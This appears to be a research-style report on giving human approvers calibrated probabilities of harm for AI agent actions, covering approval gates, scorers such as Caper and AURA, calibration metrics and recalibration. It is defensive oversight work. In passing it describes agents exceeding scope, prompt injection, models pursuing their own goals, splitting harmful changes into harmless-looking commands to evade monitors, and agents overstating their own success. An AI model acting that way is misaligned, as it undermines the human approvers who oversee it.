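# Showing human approvers calibrated risk estimates for AI agent actions

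## What an approval gate does and what a risk estimate could add

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and run external tools. A tool might search the web, edit a file, send an email or run a command on a computer. The model writes the next step, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes the step after that. One task can take dozens of these rounds.

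Each such step is an action. *AgentTrust* (2026) proposes software that checks agents' actions before they run. The software records each action's category (such as deleting a file or making a network request), the tool's name, a plain-language description, the settings passed to the tool, and the raw content, such as the exact text of a command. The description may not match what the raw content does. For example, an action described as "tidy the project folder" might run a command that deletes half of the folder.

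An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person, the approver, approves or vetoes it. The approver is often the person who set the task, though a company may assign someone else. Gates are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of them in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined.

Approval gates exist because agents can go wrong in several ways. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by Anthropic about its programming agent, lists four. An agent may understand the goal but go further than the user would allow, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. It may misjudge how far the effects of a step reach and treat a shared resource as private. Someone may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Or the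 model may pursue a goal of its own. A veto at the gate stops the action in all four cases, if the approver recognises that something is wrong.

### One request from start to finish

The same article gives an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches." Branches are separate lines of work in a shared body of code, which let one programmer work on a half-finished feature without disturbing everyone else. Each programmer has copies on their own machine, and a shared server holds the copies the whole team relies on. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a text pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

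Claude Code's Manual mode adds an approval gate. As Anthropic describes it, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. (New interactive sessions now start by default in a different mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead.) In Manual mode, the program can list the branches without asking, because listing them changes nothing. Before deleting them, it checks the command against any rules the user or employer has set, starting with those that forbid actions, then those that require a question, then those that allow actions. If no rule covers the command, the program holds it and shows a prompt on the screen.

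In Anthropic's documentation, such a prompt contains a short description, the exact command, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and a few options, mainly Yes and No. For example, the approver might see "Delete stale branches", followed by `git push origin --delete login-fix export-v2 pricing-test`. If the approver chooses Yes, the program runs the command, which deletes the branches from the server, and the agent carries on. If they choose No, the command doesn't run, and they can attach a reason, which goes to the model so that it can try another way. A No without a reason usually stops the work until the user gives a new instruction. The program enforces the answer regardless of what the model inferred about the request.

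That screen leaves out almost everything the approver needs to know to decide: whether anyone is still working on `pricing-test`, whether `export-v2` holds work that exists nowhere else, and whether "old" meant a year or a fortnight. In a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user asked for a button that would explain a command before it runs, and a reply conceded that the approval card showed only the reason for the pause.

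Sometimes even a full explanation of the command would not be enough. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that asks to send a report to an outside auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to use the tool, and the file has an unremarkable name. But several steps earlier, the agent filled that file with raw invoice rows, although the user had said to send only summary totals. Nothing in the pending action shows what happened in that earlier step.

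### Four outcomes and what the errors cost

An action is either harmful or harmless, and the approver either approves or vetoes it, which gives four outcomes. For the branches they look like this:

| | Approver approves | Approver vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| **Deletion is harmful** | Colleagues lose work they needed | The work survives, and the user can clarify the request |
| **Deletion is harmless** | Dead branches go, as the user wanted | Dead branches stay, and the user loses time |

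"Harmful" here describes what the action would do, so an approver can have good reasons for clicking Yes and still approve a harmful action.

The two errors differ considerably in the harm they do. If an approver allows a harmful deletion, a colleague may spend days reconstructing what was lost, if that is possible at all. Vetoing a harmless deletion wastes some minutes, because the agent stands idle and the user has to explain the request again or do the chore by hand. This delay recurs, though, and people who tire of it can switch the gate off (Claude Code has a setting that skips the prompts). Any evaluation of a gate therefore has to count both errors. Hossain and colleagues report the shares of both unsafe and legitimate requests that people approved, because an interface that led people to reject everything would produce no unsafe approvals.

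Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the loss from approving a harmful action and *V* the loss from vetoing a harmless one. The average loss is *pH* from approving and (1 − *p*)*V* from vetoing, so approving is better when *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *H*). If a needless veto wastes ten minutes and a harmful deletion wastes two eight-hour working days (960 minutes), the break-even point is 10/970, or about 1%. The approver should then click Yes at 0.3% but not at 4%, where they should veto the action or at least check it first, an option the formula leaves out. Probably few people could tell 0.3% from 4% by reading a line of code, so a scorer (the rules or model that assign an estimate to each action) would be useful if it could.

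### Probability, severity and calibration

The word "risk" usually covers both how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the two, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Separating them helps an approver. The probability of harm is the chance that the proposed action will cause some defined harm, such as the loss of work that exists nowhere else. In this report, "risk estimate" means a stated figure for that chance only. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, including whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a severity scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.

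The break-even point depends on how severe the harm would be. If the team keeps backups and a bad deletion takes only twenty minutes to reverse, the point rises from 1% to 33%, and an action with a 4% risk is clearly worth approving. *AgentTrust* gives each action a single label on a five-level scale from "none" to "critical", so an approver who sees "high" cannot tell from the label alone whether the harm is likely, or severe but unlikely.

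A probability is useful in this calculation only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the event happens. Under the plain definition in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), roughly 60 of 100 events with a prediction of 0.6 should occur. At a gate, about 2% of the actions scored 2% should turn out harmful. If a scorer assigns 0.5% to a group of actions of which 5% do damage, a careful approver will approve the wrong ones, and following the score more closely will make the result worse.

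Besides calibration, an approver needs discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Calibration concerns how many actions in a group will be harmful, not which ones. Suppose 2% of all the actions an agent proposes are harmful (the base rate). A scorer that assigns 2% to every action is calibrated, but it doesn't help an approver judge a particular command. The statistics of medical prediction treats calibration and discrimination as distinct properties, and *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) argues that they can respond differently when the mix of cases changes.

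### Two ways attention fails

Even an accurate risk estimate helps only if the approver pays attention to it. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes alert fatigue as the process by which busy workers become desensitised to safety alerts and then ignore them or respond badly. A large number of alerts causes it, and a high proportion of false alarms (harmless cases that the system flags) makes it worse. Wang and colleagues note that a single request for a coding agent to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they get.

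Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates commission errors, where people follow a wrong instruction from a machine, from omission errors, where they overlook a problem because the machine did not detect it. The text of the EU's law on the European Commission's *Article 14* page names automation bias and requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of it and to disregard or override the system's output.

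*Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a ward nurse who gets her third sepsis alert of the night for patients who look stable to her and, after weeks of false alarms, dismisses it by reflex. It also describes a novice who delays reporting that a patient is getting worse because the system flagged nothing. Similar things can happen at an approval gate. An approver on the fortieth prompt of the afternoon may click Yes without reading the branch names, and another may skip them because the risk estimate beside the command is "0.4%". A risk estimate might help with the first problem and cause the second, and its effect depends a lot on what it is for.

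### Three uses of an estimate

One use of a risk estimate is to filter actions, so that those above a threshold go to the approver and the rest run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions proceed with a log entry, medium-risk actions proceed with a notice and a short window, perhaps thirty seconds, for cancelling, and high-risk, irreversible or expensive actions wait for a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gets a similar effect from rules that block some actions, allow others and send the rest to a person, based on reversibility and impact. Neither scheme needs a probability. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for tool-using agents, computes a calibrated one and uses it as a graded signal for escalation. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the underlying tradeoff, using the agent's own estimate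 of being right instead of an estimate of harm. Asking takes the person's time and not asking risks an error, so the threshold depends on how bad an error would be compared with the time spent asking.

If one person answers for twenty agents, requests will queue, and a risk estimate can also determine which one the approver sees first. The order has to account for severity as well as probability, because sorting on probability alone would put a 30% chance of overwriting a scratch file ahead of a 3% chance of wiping customer records. A lone user with one paused agent has no queue to order.

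Informing, unlike these two uses, requires showing the approver a number. For example, the line "4% chance of deleting work that exists nowhere else" might appear next to a command to delete three branches. The hope is that the approver will stop and look at requests they would otherwise have approved by reflex, and spend less effort on those that need less. The estimate may also reflect facts the approver has not taken in, such as when each branch was last changed or which steps led to the request.

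A fair objection is that approvers might simply veto everything above 5% and approve everything below, which software could do faster and more cheaply without asking them. The display is useful only if approvers depart from the number in the right cases, which requires knowing something the scorer doesn't. They plausibly do. Wang and colleagues argue that a user's intent can only originate with the user, and whether "old branches" included the ones on the server is a question of intent. But an approver who knows what was meant might have vetoed the command without seeing a number. And if approvers know that only actions above 1% reach the gate, the prompt itself already tells them something about the risk. The figure can still show them whether that risk is 2% or 40%.

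The central question is whether seeing a calibrated risk estimate leads an approver to approve fewer harmful actions, without vetoing so many more harmless ones that the gain disappears. This assumes filtering and ordering are already in place, so the same actions reach the same person in the same order with or without the estimate.

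## What the risk estimate measures and how it is produced

An approver who sees only a risk score of 40 out of 100 can't tell whether it means a 40% chance of harm, a moderately severe harm, a middling average loss, or some doubt about whether the user wanted the action. Most current scorers produce something other than a probability of harm, so it helps to know what each one computes before deciding whether to show the result.

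### What "risk" can refer to

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An action with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and one with a 50% chance of losing $2,000 both have an expected loss of $1,000, so a scorer that reports expected loss gives them the same score.

An approver may still have good reasons to treat them differently. A small firm can absorb several losses of $2,000 but might not survive one of $100,000. A quick check is also more likely to find a real problem when the estimated risk is 50% than when it is 1%.

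Even an approver who cares only about average losses may do better to approve the first action and veto the second, although their expected losses are identical. If a needless veto costs $1,500, perhaps from a missed deadline, vetoing the first action costs $1,485 on average because the veto is needless 99% of the time. That is more than the $1,000 expected loss from approving it. Vetoing the second is needless only half the time, so it costs $750 on average, which is less than the $1,000 expected loss from approving it.

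Other scores measure severity alone. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) rates tools from 1 (read-only, no side effects) to 5 (large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy). The rating depends on how far the effects reach, whether anyone can reverse them and how sensitive the data is. Annotators see only a tool's name and description, so a payment tool gets the same rating whether the agent is paying a regular supplier or a stranger.

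The chance that the user did not authorise the action is another separate quantity. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs its programming agent Codex, says that a reviewer model can approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. An action can also be unauthorised but harmless. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) had people sort agents' actions into allowed, unsafe and "unrelated", the last being actions that don't advance the user's task but do no material damage.

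In practice the two are hard to separate fully, because whether an effect is harmful often depends on what the user asked for. A usable estimate therefore needs a precise definition of the harm, such as "deletes work that exists nowhere else and that the user did not ask to delete".

### Rules, prompted models and trained classifiers

The simplest scorer is a list of fixed rules that map a command's text to a decision to allow, ask or block. One of OpenAI's published rules lets Codex list and view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking. Rules take little compute and give the same answer every time. They don't produce a probability, though someone could attach one by counting how often the actions that match each rule turn out badly.

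Rules fail when the text of a command reveals little about its effect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers any Python program. Keyword matching is also error-prone. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared ways of labelling what 120 tools do (read, delete, send, spend and so on). Keyword matching produced exactly the right set of labels for 43% of the tools, compared with 72.5% for a language model.

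A language model can also give a score directly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses rules for the clear cases and asks a small Claude model to score the rest with a whole number from 0 to 100. Other systems give the model more context. The reviewer model in OpenAI's *Auto-review* gets a condensed transcript with the user's messages, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. It returns a decision with a reason.

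Such a prompt does nothing to make a score of 40 correspond to 40 harmful actions in 100, and Turan doesn't claim that the scores are calibrated. The scores also did poorly at separating dangerous actions from safe ones. On 125 coding-agent actions, any threshold low enough to catch every dangerous action also flagged nearly every safe one. Turan had picked many of the actions to be difficult, including disguised deletion commands and harmless actions that look alarming, so the result is weak evidence of how the scores would perform on a normal working day.

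A model's answers can also change between runs. Yan had a model label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones, ten times each. The action labels changed for five of the difficult tools and none of the clear ones. The model's stated confidence revealed only some of these inconsistencies.

Judging single actions well may not prevent much harm. The best model that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested classified 79.9% of all actions correctly, but only half of the actions from tasks with planted hazards, such as unrelated browsing history that the agent should leave alone. When the model guarded an agent through 45 such tasks, the number that the agent completed unsafely fell from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%).

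A trained classifier learns from examples labelled by people or other models, then assigns a label to a new action, usually using some of the action's history. Many classifiers compute a number between 0 and 1 before assigning the label, and this number can naturally serve as a risk estimate. Its meaning depends on the labels used in training. Under the criteria in *StepGuard* (2026), an action is unsafe if it follows injected instructions, relies on compromised information, exceeds the authorised scope or materially advances a harmful workflow. A classifier trained on that label combines harm and missing authorisation in one estimate, and an approver would need to know this to interpret the number correctly. Classifiers can also react to vocabulary. *TRACE* (2026), which studies guards that read an agent's whole history, attributes many false alarms to security-related words such as "disarm"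 in harmless requests.

### Averaging over several dimensions

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, split risk into dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility. For each dimension *d* and each relevant feature *c* of the context (for example, an untrusted website), a language model or a person gives a score *s* from 0 to 1. The software then computes

γ = Σ<sub>d</sub> u<sub>d</sub> Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c|d</sub> s<sub>c,d</sub>

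where *u* is the weight of a dimension and *p* is the weight of a contextual feature within it. Dividing by the total of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. The suggested thresholds approve an action below 30, apply safeguards from 30 to 60 and send it to a person above 60.

In the worked example, an agent wants to submit a sign-up form with personal data on an unfamiliar website. Consent scores 0.80, autonomy 0.72 and reversibility 0.55, and the overall score is 0.58, or 58 out of 100. The agent pauses, asks which email address to use and verifies the user's identity. The overall score is a weighted average of judgements about different concerns, so it is not a probability.

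The breakdown could be useful to an approver, since "consent 0.80" points to what needs checking. The average, however, can hide a high score on one dimension. An action that scores 1.0 on irreversibility and 0.1 on four other equally weighted dimensions gets an overall score of 28, which falls in the band for automatic approval. The framework also computes a variance that would expose this case, and it recommends reviewing such outliers, but the sample thresholds use only the average.

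The weights can hide just as much. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% to universal dimensions taken from governance frameworks, such as accountability, transparency and fairness, 40% to dimensions specific to the field, and 10% to those specific to the action. With that split, the worst possible score on the action-specific dimensions adds only ten points. They present a case study but don't measure accuracy, so we don't know whether higher scores go with more harm.

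### Running the command first

All these scorers judge an action by its description, its text or its history, but a command's effects may depend on something outside all three. For instance, `make clean` runs whatever the project's build file lists under "clean", so it may remove temporary files in one folder but could delete the source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, cuts off the network, runs the command and records which files it reads or changes and which connections it attempts. It condenses this record, typically about 60 kilobytes, into a report of about one kilobyte. A reviewer model takes the report, the user's task, the conversation and the command, and returns "allow" or "block" with a confidence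 and a reason. Caper keeps the changes if the command is allowed; otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one recorded case, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to contact outside addresses, and the reviewer blocked it.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 programming requests that can lead to leaks, deletions or weakened security. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of those has a harmless version with the same request and command. They compared Caper with six other systems, including CARE, which applies rules and passes unclear cases to a model; TS-Guard, a model that scores proposed tool calls; Claude Code's auto mode; and YoloFS,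 which shows the agent its changes afterwards so it can undo them.

| Approval method | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | n/a |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

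Some of these systems ran in different surrounding software, which makes them harder to compare. Wu and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper and kept everything else the same. Harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext fell from 62.7% with the classifier to 6.9% with Caper. On SABER, the share of tasks ending in harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Without the report, Caper's reviewer model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins and still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. When the model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observing the effects made the reviewer safer and also helped it tell the two groups apart, which prediction did not. A weaker reviewer model gained less from the report, which cut the share of twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised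 harm from 25.5% to 33.3%.

With Caper, the agent completed 48.6% of SABER tasks safely, compared with 57.4% with no approval at all, mostly because it declined or paused more often. Each task ran only once per system, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who detects the sandbox or delays the damage. Caper also can't observe effects on other machines. If an agent asked to delete branches from a shared server, the report would show an attempted connection but not the work that could be lost.

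Caper doesn't output a probability of harm either, since the reviewer's confidence is in its own verdict. But Caper's report could go to a scorer or straight to a human approver. Wu and colleagues tested it only with models.

### Whether people agree on what is risky

To train or test any of these scorers, someone has to decide which past actions were harmful. If reasonable people disagree about that, a "2% risk" means a 2% chance of harm as defined by whoever made those decisions.

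Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Here P<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers each call 90 of 100 actions safe and 10 dangerous, and they agree on 92. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on 82 on average, so kappa is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. Each reviewer called ten actions dangerous, but only six of those were the same. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers.

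Turan used a language model to simulate three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic, and one strict and compliance-minded. Each labelled the 125 coding-agent actions as safe, needing approval or to be blocked. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan wrote the personas to differ in caution, so some of this disagreement was built in, and the result doesn't measure how much real reviewers would disagree. It does show how much labels for the same actions can change with a reviewer's tolerance for risk.

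Yan found much higher agreement among people. Three annotators labelled what 120 tools do. Their agreement on the type of action was .88 by Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle several labels per item. Fleiss' kappa was .89 on whether a tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects anyone besides the user.

It seems plausible that people agree more easily on consequences than on risk, because temperament affects whether they think a tool is too dangerous more than whether they think it deletes things. But the two studies don't establish this, because they also differ in whether they used people or personas and whether they concerned tools in general or particular commands. Yan's annotators also worked only from names, descriptions and input formats, without running the tools, so they agreed on what the tools appear to do.

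People can agree on harm as well, at least with training and written criteria. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), experts who flagged harmful steps in agents' work reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82. Two specialists who judged the outputs of phone agents for *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reached a kappa between 0.69 and 0.85. Raw agreement is harder to interpret. Annotators for *AgentBoundary* (2026) gave identical scores 91.5% of the time on a four-point scale of tool-call risk, but their kappa could still be modest if most calls were safe.

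The shared criteria probably matter more than the word "risk". Some of the high figures may also reflect which cases the researchers kept. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of agents' risk awareness that is unrelated to AURA, dropped eight of 251 sampled items, four because the user's request was unclear and four because more than one label was defensible. Dropping such items is sensible when building a test, but an approval gate is most useful when the request is unclear.

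A practical response is to ask labellers about specific consequences, such as whether the deleted work existed elsewhere, and let whoever sets the threshold decide how much risk to tolerate. Someone can often check a specific consequence afterwards, but nothing that happens later can establish whether an action was "too risky".

### Harm from harmless-looking steps

The scorers above mostly rate one action at a time, so they can miss cases like the report for the auditor, where an earlier step made a permitted action harmful. The steps can also belong to different agents. In a case from *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), one agent reads data from a sensitive source and another later writes related values into a different application.

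*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a scorer misses by looking only at the final step. In one case, an agent prepares a review of a loyalty programme for a marketing partner. It selects the most frequent buyers, exports some fields, fills in a form and submits it. Submitting the form is fine if it holds only totals, but leaks personal data if it combines customers' identities with their purchases. Cong and colleagues wrote 100 such cases, each paired with a harmless version that ends in the same action.

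A model given only the final action and the company's policy caught 9% of the violations. When it also worked out from the earlier steps what the form contained, where it was going and who had approved it, it caught 96% and still passed 94% of the harmless counterparts. A set of rules that used the earlier steps without working out the resulting situation missed 92% of the violations, so access to the history wasn't enough.

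The 9% is low partly because Cong and colleagues built the cases so that the last step would look harmless. They found a smaller gap in four weeks of records from a real marketing agent, where adding the history raised detection by 49 percentage points.

A risk estimate should therefore be the probability of harm given the action and everything that led up to it. Giving the scorer a longer transcript isn't enough to produce this estimate. *BraveGuard* (2026) trains classifiers on complete runs to account for that history, but a label on a complete run doesn't show which step to hold for approval, and the run isn't finished when the approver has to decide. *TRACE* finds that even when the whole history is available, most misses involve harm spread across several steps.

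In the cases from Cong and colleagues, at least, vetoing the last action prevents the harm. An agent could also split a harmful change into commands that are each acceptable, which Wu and colleagues list among Caper's limits. Small risks add up too, even when every estimate is correct. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of harm, the chance that at least one does harm is 39%, although every action would pass a 1% threshold.

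## Making the probabilities match what happens

Turning a scorer's ratings, labels or verdicts into probabilities of harm requires comparing its past outputs with the results of the actions it scored. Repeating the comparison on new actions shows whether the probabilities are accurate.

### Measuring calibration

Let *c* be the estimate for an action and *Y* its outcome, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The scorer is calibrated if

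Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value *p* that it gives out. Exact estimates rarely repeat, so in practice people sort actions into bins of similar estimates. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean estimate in a bin and the observed share of harmful actions, weighted by the number of actions in the bin:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) |ȳ<sub>b</sub> − c̄<sub>b</sub>|

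Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that these choices can change which of two methods looks better. ECE can also look reassuringly small when harm is rare. If 2% of actions are harmful, a scorer that assigns every action a 0% risk has an ECE of only 0.02.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between estimate and outcome, so lower is better:

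BS = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> (c<sub>i</sub> − Y<sub>i</sub>)²

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that it splits into three terms. If each group *b* contains the actions that received the same estimate *c*<sub>b</sub>, and ȳ is the base rate, then

BS = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N)(c<sub>b</sub> − ȳ<sub>b</sub>)² − Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N)(ȳ<sub>b</sub> − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term, reliability, penalizes miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' harm rates differ from the base rate, and it lowers the score. The last term depends only on the base rate, so no scorer can change it.

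Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful. One scorer assigns every action a 2% probability of harm. Another assigns 8% to 200 actions, 16 of which are harmful, and 0.5% to the other 800, 4 of which are harmful.

| | 2% for every action | 8% for 200, 0.5% for 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Base-rate term | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0187 |

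Both scorers are perfectly calibrated. But with the break-even point of about 1% from the branch-deletion example, an approver using the first would veto or check all 1,000 actions, while one using the second would veto or check only 200, which include most of the harmful ones. The Brier scores differ by only 5% because the base-rate term dominates when harm is rare. A Brier score of 0.02 therefore means little without the score from predicting the base rate for every action.

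### Turning raw scores into probabilities

Recalibration starts with a set of actions that the scorer did not train on, each with its raw score and its outcome. The two usual methods each fit a different kind of curve to these pairs.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the raw score *s*:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(as + b)</sup>)

A computer tries values of *a* and *b* until it finds the pair that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. If a scorer rates actions from 0 to 100 and the fit gives *a* = 0.08 and *b* = −7, a score of 20 becomes 0.45%, a score of 40 becomes 2.2% and a score of 60 becomes 10%. The scorer then applies the same curve to each new action's score.

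A simpler related method, temperature scaling, adjusts one number to make all the estimates more or less extreme. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that this cut the ECE of a content-safety model from 4.3% to 1.5%. When a version of the model reasoned before answering, 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, which left almost no range for setting a threshold.

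Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the actions by score and looks for places where the harm rate falls as the score rises. Wherever that happens, it merges the neighbours and gives them their joint average, and it repeats this until no reversals remain. The real method starts from single actions, but bands of 200 show the idea:

| Raw score | Harmful out of 200 | Observed rate | Isotonic estimate |
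|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 21–40 | 2 | 1% | 0.75% |
| 41–60 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| 61–80 | 3 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 81–100 | 10 | 5% | 5% |

Isotonic regression can follow curves that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more data and can fit noise. The 0% in the first row is especially dangerous at an approval gate, since 200 harmless actions don't show that the next one is safe.

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression makes a scorer better at distinguishing risky actions from safe ones. Isotonic regression keeps the scores in the same order, apart from creating ties, and so does Platt scaling as long as *a* is positive. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agent actions and found that isotonic regression reduced ECE by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%. Lin and colleagues found a more extreme case when they asked a small Llama model, at each step of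 a simulated household task, how likely it was to succeed. Its answers ranked successes and failures worse than chance. Isotonic regression replaced them all with values close to the average success rate, which brought the calibration error below 0.001 but left the estimates useless for distinguishing likely successes from likely failures.

### A test on 128 plans

*NEXUS*, from July 2026, reports figures from before and after calibration for a system that scores agents' plans. A logistic regression computes a raw probability from nine features of a plan, such as its length, its cost and whether any step is irreversible. The researchers fitted both methods on about 60 plans and tested them on 128 held-out plans.

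| | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

The researchers chose Platt scaling, partly because it is more stable with so few calibration plans. They also say it had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Their table contradicts this, but the difference is only 0.001, which is too small for 128 plans to settle. With 15 bins, the average bin holds eight or nine plans. If the true rate in a bin of eight is 50%, chance alone typically shifts the observed share by about 18 percentage points. A test this small can reveal large errors, but it can't show that an estimate of 1% is right, especially as only 25 of the plans were safe.

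The other 103 plans, about 80%, were unsafe, because the researchers generated the set from templates to test detection. At a gate where 2% of plans are unsafe, the odds of harm would be about 200 times lower if safe and unsafe plans otherwise looked as they did in the test. A stated 70% from the same scorer would then correspond to a true risk of about 1.1%. Anyone who installs such a scorer has to recalibrate it on ordinary traffic.

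Some of the reported figures also conflict. The calibrated scorer missed 64 of the 103 unsafe plans when used alone with a threshold of 0.70. Each of those plans therefore had an estimate below 0.70 and a squared error above 0.09. Even if every other estimate was perfect, the Brier score would be above 0.045, but the table gives 0.041. The training, validation and test sets also add up to 491 plans, although the whole benchmark has 428, so some plans may appear in more than one set. The improvement is plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

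### Asking a language model for the probability

Language models tend to be overconfident on agent tasks, so asking one for a probability and showing approvers the answer would be easier but could mislead them. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a success rate of 77%.

Stronger models predict their own success better than weaker ones, but still not well. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. The small model Qwen3.5-9B was off by 38 and 41 points. On the first benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21. It completed 72.8% of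 its attempts there, so predicting 72.8% for every task would have scored 0.20 or better.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is still useful for ranking but needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a probability. Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent when its confidence matched the eventual outcome. The agent got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. An approval gate needs even finer estimates, for individual actions.

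Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Scalable Delphi*, but for a different kind of question. They gave panels of language models the scores of several agents on cybersecurity benchmarks and asked them to predict the score of another. ECE was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points for the two frontier models they tested. A benchmark score averages over many tasks, and the panels could see how similar agents had done, whereas a scorer judging whether to delete `export-v2` has a single action to assess and no such scores to consult.

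All of these studies measure whether an agent succeeds, not whether it causes harm. An agent can fail without damaging anything, or succeed at something the user never wanted. Studies of models that classify harmful content are more relevant. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the best-calibrated classifier it tested had an average ECE of 0.0875, and that some of the most accurate ones had less reliable confidence. An error that large at the low end of the scale would make a 1% threshold unreliable. Newer models already in use may be better calibrated, but researchers would need to test this on actions and the harm they cause.

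### When almost nothing goes wrong

If a scorer gives 3,000 actions an estimate of 0.01% and none of them does harm, the true harm rate could still be about 0.1%, ten times the estimate. With a true rate *r*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent actions is (1 − *r*)<sup>n</sup>. For 3,000 actions, this chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.1%, so we can rule out only rates above that with 95% confidence. In general, *n* harmless outcomes put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate at this confidence level, so supporting an estimate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless outcomes.

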